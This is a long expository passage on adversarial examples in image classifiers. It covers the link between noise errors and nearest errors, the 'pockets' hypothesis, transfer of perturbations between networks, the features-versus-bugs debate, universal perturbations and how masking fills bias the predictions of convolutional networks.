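*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) builds its argument on this. Suppose a linear model for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values, misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of an image at σ = 0.1. A typical noisy version is 5.54 away from the original, while the nearest error is only 0.23 away. So even with this low error rate in strong noise, the model must have adversarial examples about 24 times closer to the original than the typical noisy image.

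To see whether real networks behave this way, they found the σ at which a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, and used projected gradient descent to find the nearest error. They tested ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, models trained on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Most results lay close to the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained model departed from it the most, and its nearest errors were further away than they would be for a linear model.

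Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and errors under noise are two signs of the same phenomenon, and that explaining them doesn't require an unusual boundary. This is consistent with the √d result, which explains the large gap in size between optimised perturbations and noise using a single flat boundary that both have to cross.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far away errors can be for any model. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit, and the five models tested came close to it.

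The theorem is about noisy images, but adversarial examples start from clean ones. A network could be right everywhere inside a ball of radius σ√d around the clean image and wrong everywhere outside. It would then misclassify about half of the noisy copies, even though the nearest error is σ√d from the clean image. For clean images, the evidence for the link therefore comes from the measurements. One known exception is an adversarially trained MNIST model that resisted small optimised perturbations better than an ordinary model but did no better under noise.

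If adversarial examples and errors on noisy images share a cause, training on noise should help against adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise of up to 0.4 per pixel value helped moderately. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier seen almost no benefit on MNIST. They trained one network on random shifts of plus or minus ε and another on shifts spread evenly between −ε and ε. The fast gradient sign method still fooled the first on 86.2% of the digits and the second on 90.4%, about as often as it fooled a network trained without noise.

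The formula suggests why. If ε was 0.25, as in their attack, a network can keep its error rate to 1% under Gaussian noise of that strength with a boundary just 0.58 away from the digit. The attack changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.25, which moves the image a distance of 7. Protecting against it through noise alone would require training on far stronger noise, which would obscure most of the digit.

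The shared cause also does not extend to every kind of image corruption. In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training helped CIFAR-10 models with noise and blur but lowered their accuracy on images with strongly reduced contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. A network's behaviour under noise therefore may not predict its behaviour under a mask.

### The "pockets" hypothesis

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around an image. They suggested that these examples might be extremely rare but densely scattered, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers, so that there is one near virtually every test image. This could explain how a network can do so well on test images and still fail on images so close to them. They did not know how often adversarial examples appear.

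This picture makes two claims, that sampling rarely finds errors and that the errors lie in pockets. In the linear example, the first is true and the second is false. Everything beyond the boundary is an error, and that region fills half of the space, yet noise with the same distortion as the shortest change has a chance of only about 10⁻¹⁷² of landing there. Sampling's failure to find errors is therefore no evidence that they lie in pockets.

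Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a general version for a flat boundary. If a point is drawn uniformly from a ball around the input whose radius is k times the distance to the boundary, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most ½(1 − 1/k²)^(d/2), which shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions d. They then tested 2,000 random changes per image. On CIFAR-10, with networks that each separated two classes, at least one change succeeded on 0.17% of the vulnerable test images when the changes were up to twice as long as the adversarial one. This rose to 2.57% at up to five times the length and 40.57% at up to ten times. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was 2.5% at up to ten times the length.

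These hits are rare, but still far more common than a flat boundary at the measured distance would allow. For CIFAR-10 and k = 10, each sample would have at most about a one in ten million chance of crossing such a boundary, so 2,000 samples should succeed on fewer than one image in 5,000. Sutton and colleagues probably overestimated the distance because they searched along a single gradient direction. If the boundary were half as far away, about 0.3% of the samples would cross it, and 2,000 samples would usually include a few hits. Curved boundaries could have the same effect. Either way, the extra hits are evidence against the idea of pockets, which would make sampling find fewer errors than a flat boundary would.

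Goodfellow and colleagues followed a network's output along the direction of a fast-gradient-sign perturbation and found errors in long unbroken stretches. They argued that the direction matters much more than the exact point, and that errors are not finely scattered through space in small pockets. Ford and colleagues drew slices through a clean image, an error found with noise and an error found by search. Both errors lay in the same connected region, and its edge looked nearly straight.

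In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) added noise to adversarial images. If these images sat in tiny pockets, a little noise should restore the correct label. Restoring it for all of them took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation, especially on ImageNet. The unaltered images were even more stable under noise. Tabacof and Valle took these results to mean that adversarial regions are not isolated, but are less well-behaved than the regions around correctly classified images.

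A flat boundary would produce the same asymmetry, so the difference in stability is not evidence of pockets either. The search stops just past the boundary, which leaves the adversarial image much closer to it than the original is. The ImageNet network takes roughly 147,000 pixel values. At that size, an image that is past the boundary by 1% of ρ is almost four standard deviations from it, measured for noise with the same distortion as the perturbation. For an MNIST digit, the same 1% is only 0.28 standard deviations, and 39% of the noisy copies would cross back.

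A single flat boundary is still too simple a model of the space around an image. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* and the slices concern the direction toward one wrong label, but there are many wrong labels. In one slice by Ford and colleagues, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda at σ = 0.08 were classified as miniature poodles. If the poodle boundary were flat, that rate would put it 0.246 from the image, and a search found a poodle at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the indri region were a half-space starting at that distance, it would contain 38% of the noisy copies, so unless the network labeled that many of them indris, the region is smaller than a half-space.

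*Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that, when added to more than a hundred different ImageNet photographs, make the network assign each one a separately chosen class. From this it estimates, using a simple formula rather than a count, that there are around 10¹⁰⁰ distinct regions of confident classification around every image. The estimate covers more than the nearest errors. If it is even roughly right, small regions do exist in enormous numbers, and the 2013 picture was wrong mainly in supposing that a network's nearest mistakes must be hidden in them.

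## Whether optimised perturbations work on other networks and other images

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether perturbations optimised for one network also work on others. They took the six MNIST models whose minimum distortions they had compared, and ran the perturbed digits that each model always misclassified through the other five. If the perturbations exploited only accidents of one network's training, they would cause no more errors in the other networks than random noise of the same size. The evidence about other images comes from later work.

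### Six models and each other's adversarial examples

Each row of the table names the model the search ran on, and the other columns give the share of the resulting digits that each model mislabelled. The linear models differ in weight decay, and "100–100" means two hidden layers of 100 units each.

| Search run on | Distortion | Linear, 0.0001 | Linear, 0.01 | Linear, 1 | 100–100 | 200–200 | Autoencoder |
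|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, 0.01 | 0.10 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100–100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200–200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
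| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| None (random noise) | 0.3 | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| None (unaltered digits) | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

The two networks with two hidden layers made no errors on the unaltered digits, so any errors they made on altered digits came from the alteration. Perturbations made for the 200–200 network caused the 100–100 network to misclassify 20.3% of the digits, and those made for the 100–100 network caused the 200–200 network to misclassify 6.6%. Random noise with a larger distortion caused no errors in either network.

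The error rates in the linear columns are harder to interpret, because these models already get many training digits wrong. The model with the strongest weight decay mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered digits and 21.1% of the digits perturbed for the 100–100 network, so the second figure is not evidence of transfer.

Larger perturbations also transfer better. Those made for the most strongly regularised linear model caused errors in the two networks with two hidden layers almost half the time, but their distortion was more than twice what a search on either network needs. Size alone doesn't explain these errors, since noise with a distortion of 0.3 caused errors on at most 5% of the digits.

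### Two halves of MNIST

All six models had trained on the same digits, so they might have learned the same quirks of that sample. To rule this out, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits in half. They trained a 100–100 network and a 123–456 network on the first half, and another 100–100 network on the second. They perturbed test digits, which none of the three had seen in training.

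| Search run on | Distortion | 100–100, first half | 123–456, first half | 100–100, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–100, first half | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| 123–456, first half | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| 100–100, second half | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 100–100, first half, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| 123–456, first half, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
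| 100–100, second half, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations made for the first 100–100 network had little effect on its counterpart trained on the second half of the data. The counterpart's error rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise. When the perturbations were enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, its error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

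The paper's printed formula for this enlargement contains a slip. It divides each change by its L2 norm and multiplies the result by 0.1. The resulting change has length 0.1 and a distortion of 0.1/28, or about 0.004, far below the original 0.06. Szegedy and colleagues must have divided by the root-mean-square value instead. They also describe the increase from 0.06 to 0.1 as 40%, but it is about two-thirds.

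A little geometry shows why a modest enlargement makes such a difference. Suppose that both networks are roughly linear near a digit, that their nearest boundaries lie at distances ρ₁ and ρ₂, and that θ is the angle between the shortest routes to those boundaries. The search on the first network finds a change of length ρ₁ along its own shortest route. Someone who stretches this change by a factor k moves the digit kρ₁·cos θ towards the second boundary, so the change fools the second network if

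kρ₁·cos θ > ρ₂.

If the two distances are equal and k is 1, this fails for any angle above zero. A perturbation that only just fools its own network is therefore the hardest to transfer. If a digit's distance to the second network's boundary corresponds to the average distortion of 0.058, a perturbation with a distortion of 0.1 needs a cosine of at least 0.58. Two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. The 43% error rate therefore suggests that the two networks have strongly related weak directions at many digits.

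The experiment only partly supports the claim that the perturbations are not "a random artifact of learning". They did better than noise on a network trained on different digit images, which a random artifact would not have done. But about 94% of the unenlarged perturbations failed on the second-half network, so their exact form depends on the network. The training sample matters as well. After enlargement, the two networks trained on the first half mislabelled 96% to 98% of each other's adversarial examples, but only 22% to 50% were mislabelled across halves. Szegedy and colleagues write that the effectiveness "decreases considerably" on a disjoint training set. Three small networks are also too few to show much about how transfer varies from one training run to the next.

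### Transfer between current vision models

Modern searches can produce perturbations that transfer much better. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred methods on 1,000 photographs. They ran most of the searches on ResNet-50, let each pixel value change by up to 16 steps out of 255, and tested the results on other networks. One of these was ViT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and has a very different design. These are some of the success rates:

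| Search on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Many small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Many small steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| Random transformations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

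The single crude step fooled ResNet-50 only half the time, while many small steps fooled it almost always, yet the single step transferred better to other networks. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the longer search adapts the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that other networks lack. The best methods counter this by using gradients from many altered copies of the image or from points near it, which favours perturbations that work under varied conditions.

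These perturbations are large. A change of 16 steps in every pixel value is a distortion of 0.063, almost ten times the average that made AlexNet label images as ostriches. The success rate counts every wrong label, so the lowest rates may include photographs that a network would have mislabelled without the perturbation.

How well perturbations transfer also depends on how the network used for the search was trained. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, ran searches on four small networks and tested the results on eight larger ones, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the same limit of 16 steps. Adversarially trained targets kept an average accuracy of 48.09% when the perturbations came from ordinary networks, but only 13.16% when they came from other adversarially trained ones. Ordinary targets kept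 32.88% and 26.58% respectively. Adversarial training, which protects a network against direct attack, can therefore make it a better source of attacks on other networks.

### Features that people do not see

Networks with different designs and training samples still learn from the same kind of data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this explains transfer. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary has changed every image, within a set limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible:

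E[min over δ of y·f(x+δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not a person could see it. Two networks trained on similar images will therefore tend to learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses one of these features will affect both networks.

To test whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image under that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unperturbed images with correct labels.

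When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a simplified version of ImageNet it reached 87.9%. Part of this accuracy could come from perturbations that slightly strengthen a visible feature of the target class. In a second experiment they therefore always gave the same wrong label to the same original class. If every dog is labelled "cat", the visible features of the dog pictures teach the network to call dogs cats. The network still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real cats.

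They then trained five network designs on a set of the second kind, with perturbations made for a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Shared non-robust features would produce this pattern, though five designs is a small sample.

### Adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a search can also find perturbations without such features. He took a ResNet-18 as the network to fool, and trained ten more from different random starting weights. His search minimised

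loss(f, x, target label) + average loss(fᵢ, x, correct label),

where f is the network to fool and the fᵢ are the other ten. The first term pushes the image towards the wrong label on f, and the second penalises any change that also misleads the others.

With changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, this search succeeded on f for 98.6% of images. A freshly trained ResNet-18 not used in the search gave the target label to only 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for projected gradient descent without the second term. With a limit on the L2 norm instead, the transfer rates were 1.7% for this search and 82.5% for projected gradient descent without the second term.

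Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-training experiment. A network trained on his examples classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on examples from projected gradient descent. The network trained on his examples had learned to apply the shifted labels to what was visible in the pictures.

He also built a dataset that, he argues, contains no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then altered its prediction on almost all test images. Training for a single pass over the data gave a robust network,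 so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

In their reply, published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that his examples fit their account of transfer, since the examples don't transfer to other networks and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. That seems right, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. An ordinary search makes whatever changes raise the loss, so its result probably mixes features that other networks share with quirks of one network. Nakkiran's second term removes the shared features, while the methods that transfer well favour them.

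Nakkiran makes a stronger argument against the definition. He argues that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on altered images. If so, every dataset has non-robust features, and we learn little about the data from the definition. The training experiments don't depend on the definition, but they don't show what the networks are picking up.

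*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. This would help explain why Awad and colleagues found that perturbations made on robust networks transfer best. Such perturbations should transfer badly if transfer depended only on features that robust networks have learned to ignore. A limit of 16 steps may also be large enough to change the features that robust networks use.

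Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the mechanism inside the network. A layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions representing them cannot all be at right angles. Strengthening one feature then slightly strengthens or weakens others, and a perturbation can combine many of these small effects. In small artificial networks, where they could calculate the best perturbation in advance, projected gradient descent found perturbations that had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated one. Transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike.

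Stevinson and colleagues present this overlap as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models, changing the overlap changes robustness and changing robustness changes the overlap. In a ResNet-18, they could test only whether changing robustness changes the overlap, because they had no way to control the overlap. It is still unknown how much of the transfer between large image classifiers comes from this mechanism.

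### Artifacts that carry information

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner objects to the choice between real features and random noise, and adds a third possibility, the artifact. An artifact is a systematic pattern produced by the way an instrument processes the world. One of his examples is a lens flare. A viewer can use it to work out where the light sources are and how bright they are, but its shape depends as much on the camera as on the scene. Another is the migraine aura that flickering sunlight reliably gave him in a forest in Germany. The aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

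The mislabelled-training experiment shows that the patterns in perturbations help predict labels, so they aren't pure noise. But lens flares, which come from the camera rather than the scene, would pass a similar test. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the patterns are features of dogs and cats rather than products of how networks process pictures of them.

Buckner suggests checking whether the same pattern appears when researchers use many different methods on the same data. Transfer from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer is some evidence of this kind, but it is not conclusive because the networks share training data and much of their training method. They could therefore produce similar artifacts, just as two cameras with similar lenses produce similar flares. Buckner also notes that what counts as an artifact depends on the purpose, since a film director may want lens flare.

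Szegedy and colleagues denied only that the perturbations are random accidents of one training run. A perturbation that is not such an accident can still be an artifact in Buckner's sense. Masking artifacts are different from both, and may or may not carry information.

### A pattern for many networks and one picture

A perturbation can work on many networks because it matches something in the picture itself. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) made perturbations for 200 ImageNet photographs on 270 networks. For each photograph, they used ten slightly noisy copies per network and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. A single perturbation looked like noise, but the average for a photograph of a shark showed the shark's outline, with light and dark reversed. People who saw only the averaged perturbations chose the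 correct class 80.7% of the time from a list of twenty, where guessing would give 5%.

Menn and colleagues then scaled the perturbations so that each pixel value changed by 0.02 and tested them on four networks outside the 270. Perturbations from one ResNet-50, which was among the four, lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to 63.3%. The averaged perturbations lowered it to 13.2%. Applying only the part inside the object's outline lowered accuracy much more than applying only the background part.

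These searches only had to produce some wrong label, and the easiest way to do that often seems to be to weaken what is already in the picture. A faint negative of a shark cancels a shark in the same place, but there is little reason to expect it to make a network misclassify a picture of a teapot. Menn and colleagues did not test this, but their result shows how a perturbation could work on hundreds of networks and still be specific to one image.

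### One change for most images

Some perturbations do work on almost any picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for a single change v that alters a network's label on most photographs. Their algorithm builds it up image by image:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Add v to the next image x. If this already changes the label, move on.
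3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes x+v across the boundary, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest change that respects the limit.
5. Go through the images again until v changes the label on the required share of them.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) computed a single perturbation for each of six networks, using 10,000 training images and changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each perturbation was then added to 50,000 photographs that had not been used to compute it. This changed the network's predicted label on 77.8% of the photographs for VGG-19, the most resistant network, and on 93.7% for VGG-F, the least resistant. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, still changed the label on more than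 30% of new photographs.

The changes also carried over to other networks, though less well. The one made for VGG-19 fooled the other five on 53.6% to 73.5% of photographs, and the one made for GoogLeNet on 39.2% to 46.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got different universal perturbations for the same network when they shuffled the training images, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two. Most of the fooled photographs received one of a few dominant labels, which may occupy large regions of the space of images.

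A universal change has to be much larger than a change for a single image. In another test, they limited the universal change to an L2 norm of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale, a distortion of about 0.02 for a 224 by 224 colour image. They estimate that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical photograph. This estimate is √d times the norm of the smallest change that fools the network, where d is the number of values in the image. Since √d is about 388, the smallest change has a norm of only about 50. The universal change is therefore about forty times as large as a change tailored to one photograph, and a tenth as large as the noise.

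### What one image's perturbation does to another

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues included a control that comes close to directly testing image-specificity. They took an ordinary perturbation made for one randomly chosen photograph, scaled it to various norms and added it to the validation photographs. It fooled CaffeNet, a network much like AlexNet, far less often than the universal perturbation did at comparable norms, whether they had made it with DeepFool or with the fast gradient sign method. At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of the photographs, and random noise fooled it on 10%.

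This length is about forty times that of a typical DeepFool perturbation. At its original length, the perturbation would presumably fool the network on very few other photographs, mainly ones already close to a decision boundary. This is good evidence that ordinary perturbations lose most of their effect on other images, though it comes from one network and one selected photograph.

The condition for transfer between networks also applies to two images on the same network, with ρ₁ and ρ₂ now standing for the images' distances from that network's boundaries. If the distances are equal and the first image's perturbation is stretched by a factor of forty, it fools the network on the second image when cos θ is above 0.025. That is a very slight alignment, but about ten times what two random directions would have. If the boundaries are flat enough for the formula to hold at this length, many pairs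 of photographs are evidently less aligned than this.

However, each image's perturbation is partly made up of directions that also matter for other images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the direction of the smallest perturbation for many photographs, then looked for a small set of directions that captured most of them. A random change of norm 2,000, drawn from the space spanned by the 100 directions that captured the most, fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for a random change in the full space.

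Perturbations are least image-specific in a linear classifier. The shortest change from class j to class k always points along the difference between their weights, so its direction depends on the image only through its current label and the nearest wrong class. With ten classes, these directions span at most nine dimensions. In a deep network, the gradient varies from image to image, so perturbations can be image-specific.

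Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, varied the amount of one fixed pattern in many CIFAR-10 images and plotted the class scores that deep networks gave them. Along certain directions, the curves had nearly the same shape for every image. One pattern, which they describe as "stray gashes", raised the score for "frog" whether they added or subtracted it, and changed the classification of a bird to "frog". The score is roughly a sum of separate terms, one per direction, so the effect of adding the pattern hardly depends on the rest of the image. They also found that the networks rely on these same directions to classify ordinary images, which makes universal perturbations less surprising and harder to remove without losing accuracy.

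### From one image to many

Park, Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of perturbation directly in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021). They used projected gradient descent for both, with the same size limit and a chosen target label. A per-image search lowers the loss on one image, while a universal search lowers the average loss over a set of K images:

minimise the average of loss(x+δ, target label) over the K images.

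On a ten-class version of ImageNet, the universal perturbations contained patches that a person could recognise, such as the heads of birds or cats, and these patches accounted for most of their effect. The per-image perturbations looked like noise and depended on exact alignment with the image. When Park and colleagues shifted a per-image perturbation by more than eight pixels and added it to the same image, its success rate fell to 10%, which is chance level. Universal perturbations still worked on many images after such shifts. A perturbation that fails on its own image after a small shift is unlikely to work on a different image, where the features are in different positions.

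Universal perturbations work on more images, but they transferred less well than per-image perturbations to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16, so working on more images doesn't imply working on more networks. They were also weaker in the mislabelled-training experiment, where networks trained on them reached 23.2% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 74.5% for per-image perturbations.

Park and colleagues also varied K, and the accuracy in the training experiment changed as follows:

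| Images in the search (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The recognisable patches became obvious only when the search covered about 64 images or more. A search over eight images gives something in between, so there is no sharp line between the two kinds of perturbation.

The perturbations in Szegedy et al. (2013) are probably largely image-specific, because the search scored each one on a single image and did not select for changes that worked on others. Brocki and Chung attributed this specificity to optimisation, but the same kind of optimiser, scored on many images, finds a change that also works on images it has never used. An optimised pattern can therefore be expected to be image-specific only if the search ran on a single image, and even then some of its effect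 may carry over to others.

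## What masking does to a prediction when the mask is not optimised

Masking involves no search over pixel values, and it changes a picture far more than an optimised perturbation does. If the pixel values average 0.5, painting half of the picture black gives a distortion of about 0.35 or more, over fifty times the average distortion of the perturbations that made AlexNet label photographs as ostriches. Changes this large can alter the prediction without thousands of tiny effects that all push the score the same way. A network can also respond to the covered area as if it were part of the scene.

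### How a fill adds evidence

Blurring, constant colours, noise and cropping all remove evidence from a picture. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, observed that each also introduces new evidence. Painting part of a photograph green may add evidence of grass, which can raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe".

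Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a zebra a logit of 5 for "zebra" and 3 for "giraffe", and a green patch then covers some of the stripes. Losing those stripes lowers the zebra logit to 4, which would not change the label by itself. If the green also raises the giraffe logit to 4.5, the label changes to "giraffe". On a photograph of a giraffe, the same green would make up for some of the lost evidence, and the covered part would seem less important than it was. The fill colour can therefore make an importance estimator look better or worse than it is.

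A black pixel, like a green one, can carry meaning, even though a pixel with the value 0 adds nothing to the score in a linear model. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A real level of 0 would be fatal, so setting the input to 0 does not mark the level as unknown. For photographs, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a ResNet-50 often predicted "black grouse" when they blacked out the bird in pictures of prairie grouse.

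A black mask also removes nothing from an area that is already black. Blacking out the dark back of a killer whale hardly changes the picture, even if the network relies heavily on that area. Mean grey has the same problem with grey objects, and blur has it with smooth areas. Dabkowski and Gal mention seashores and mountains as scenes where blur removes little.

An image made only of a neutral fill should give almost equal logits for all classes. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) tested this, and for most of the fills it tried, the model confidently predicted some class. The paper also measured how much information each fill removed, using the fall in the logits, and how far it moved the image from ordinary ones, using distances between the model's internal features. No existing fill did well on both measures.

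The fill can even determine which importance estimator performs best. Picard and colleagues prove this for linear models, which have no out-of-distribution problem in the usual sense. Setting a pixel to 0 changes the score by the pixel's weight times its value, so the best ranking uses that product. Adding random noise changes the score in proportion to the weight alone, so the best ranking ignores the pixel's value. In the four-pixel image from the Stanford lecture, blacking out the first three pixels one at a time lowers the "dog" score by 84, 300.3 and 50.4, so the second pixel matters most and the third least. The correct order reverses under noise, where only the weights matter, because these are 1.5, 1.3 and 2.1.

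### Mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how black squares affect a whole network's predictions. They introduced the term missingness bias for the systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by how missing pixels are represented. They divided ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of the squares.

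Jain and colleagues painted the removed squares black for a ResNet-50, because a convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels and needs a value at every position. They compared it with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, which first turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could drop the tokens of the removed squares.

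Both networks were trained on ImageNet, with the training images varied only by random cropping and flipping, and tested on 10,000 photographs. The squares were removed in three orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. The same ResNet-50 saliency map was used to rank the squares for both networks.

When half of the squares were removed at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the ViT's stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. The ResNet's predictions shifted this way in all three removal orders. For one photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black, while the ViT predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". A picture scattered with black squares looks something like a crossword puzzle, so the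 ResNet's predictions fit the mask better than the animal.

The ResNet's predictions flipped rapidly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient squares first. Losing those squares should do little harm at first, so lost information was probably not the main cause. They also measured how closely each new label was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to the original. When the ViT changed its prediction, the new label was usually still related to the old one.

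The result held for several other convolutional networks, for irregular regions instead of squares, and for masks filled with the mean colour or random colours instead of black. Very large squares and blur caused less bias, but blur left some of the information in place, since a person could still roughly recognise the objects in fully blurred pictures. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained against changes with an L2 norm of up to 3 showed the same drift. Resistance to small optimised perturbations therefore gave no general protection against masks, which change the image much more.

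ViT-S differs from the ResNet in both its architecture and how squares are removed, so either could explain the difference in bias. Jain and colleagues separated the two causes by also painting squares black for the ViT. It was still much less biased than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar gap with half of the image content removed. DeiT-S, another transformer, had 70% accuracy, while a ResNet-50 had 0.1%, the rate for guessing among 1,000 classes. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that DeiT models also benefit from training on partly greyed-out pictures, so architecture alone does not explain this gap.

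Jain and colleagues then retrained their two networks with a random half of the squares removed from each training image. The ResNet's predictions became much more stable, while the ViT behaved almost as before. Hooker and colleagues had obtained a similar recovery when they masked single pixels with mean grey.

### Why scattered squares do so much harm

A mask also creates edges. Many filters in the first layers of a convolutional network respond to sudden changes in brightness. A simple one might subtract each pixel value from the value to its right. On a uniform sky with values of 0.7, it gives 0 everywhere, but it gives −0.7 at the left edge of a black square and 0.7 at the right edge. Balasubramanian and Feizi saw unusually strong activations along the edge of a masked region after the first few layers of a ResNet-50. They suspect that the abrupt transition activates the filters that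 detect edges.

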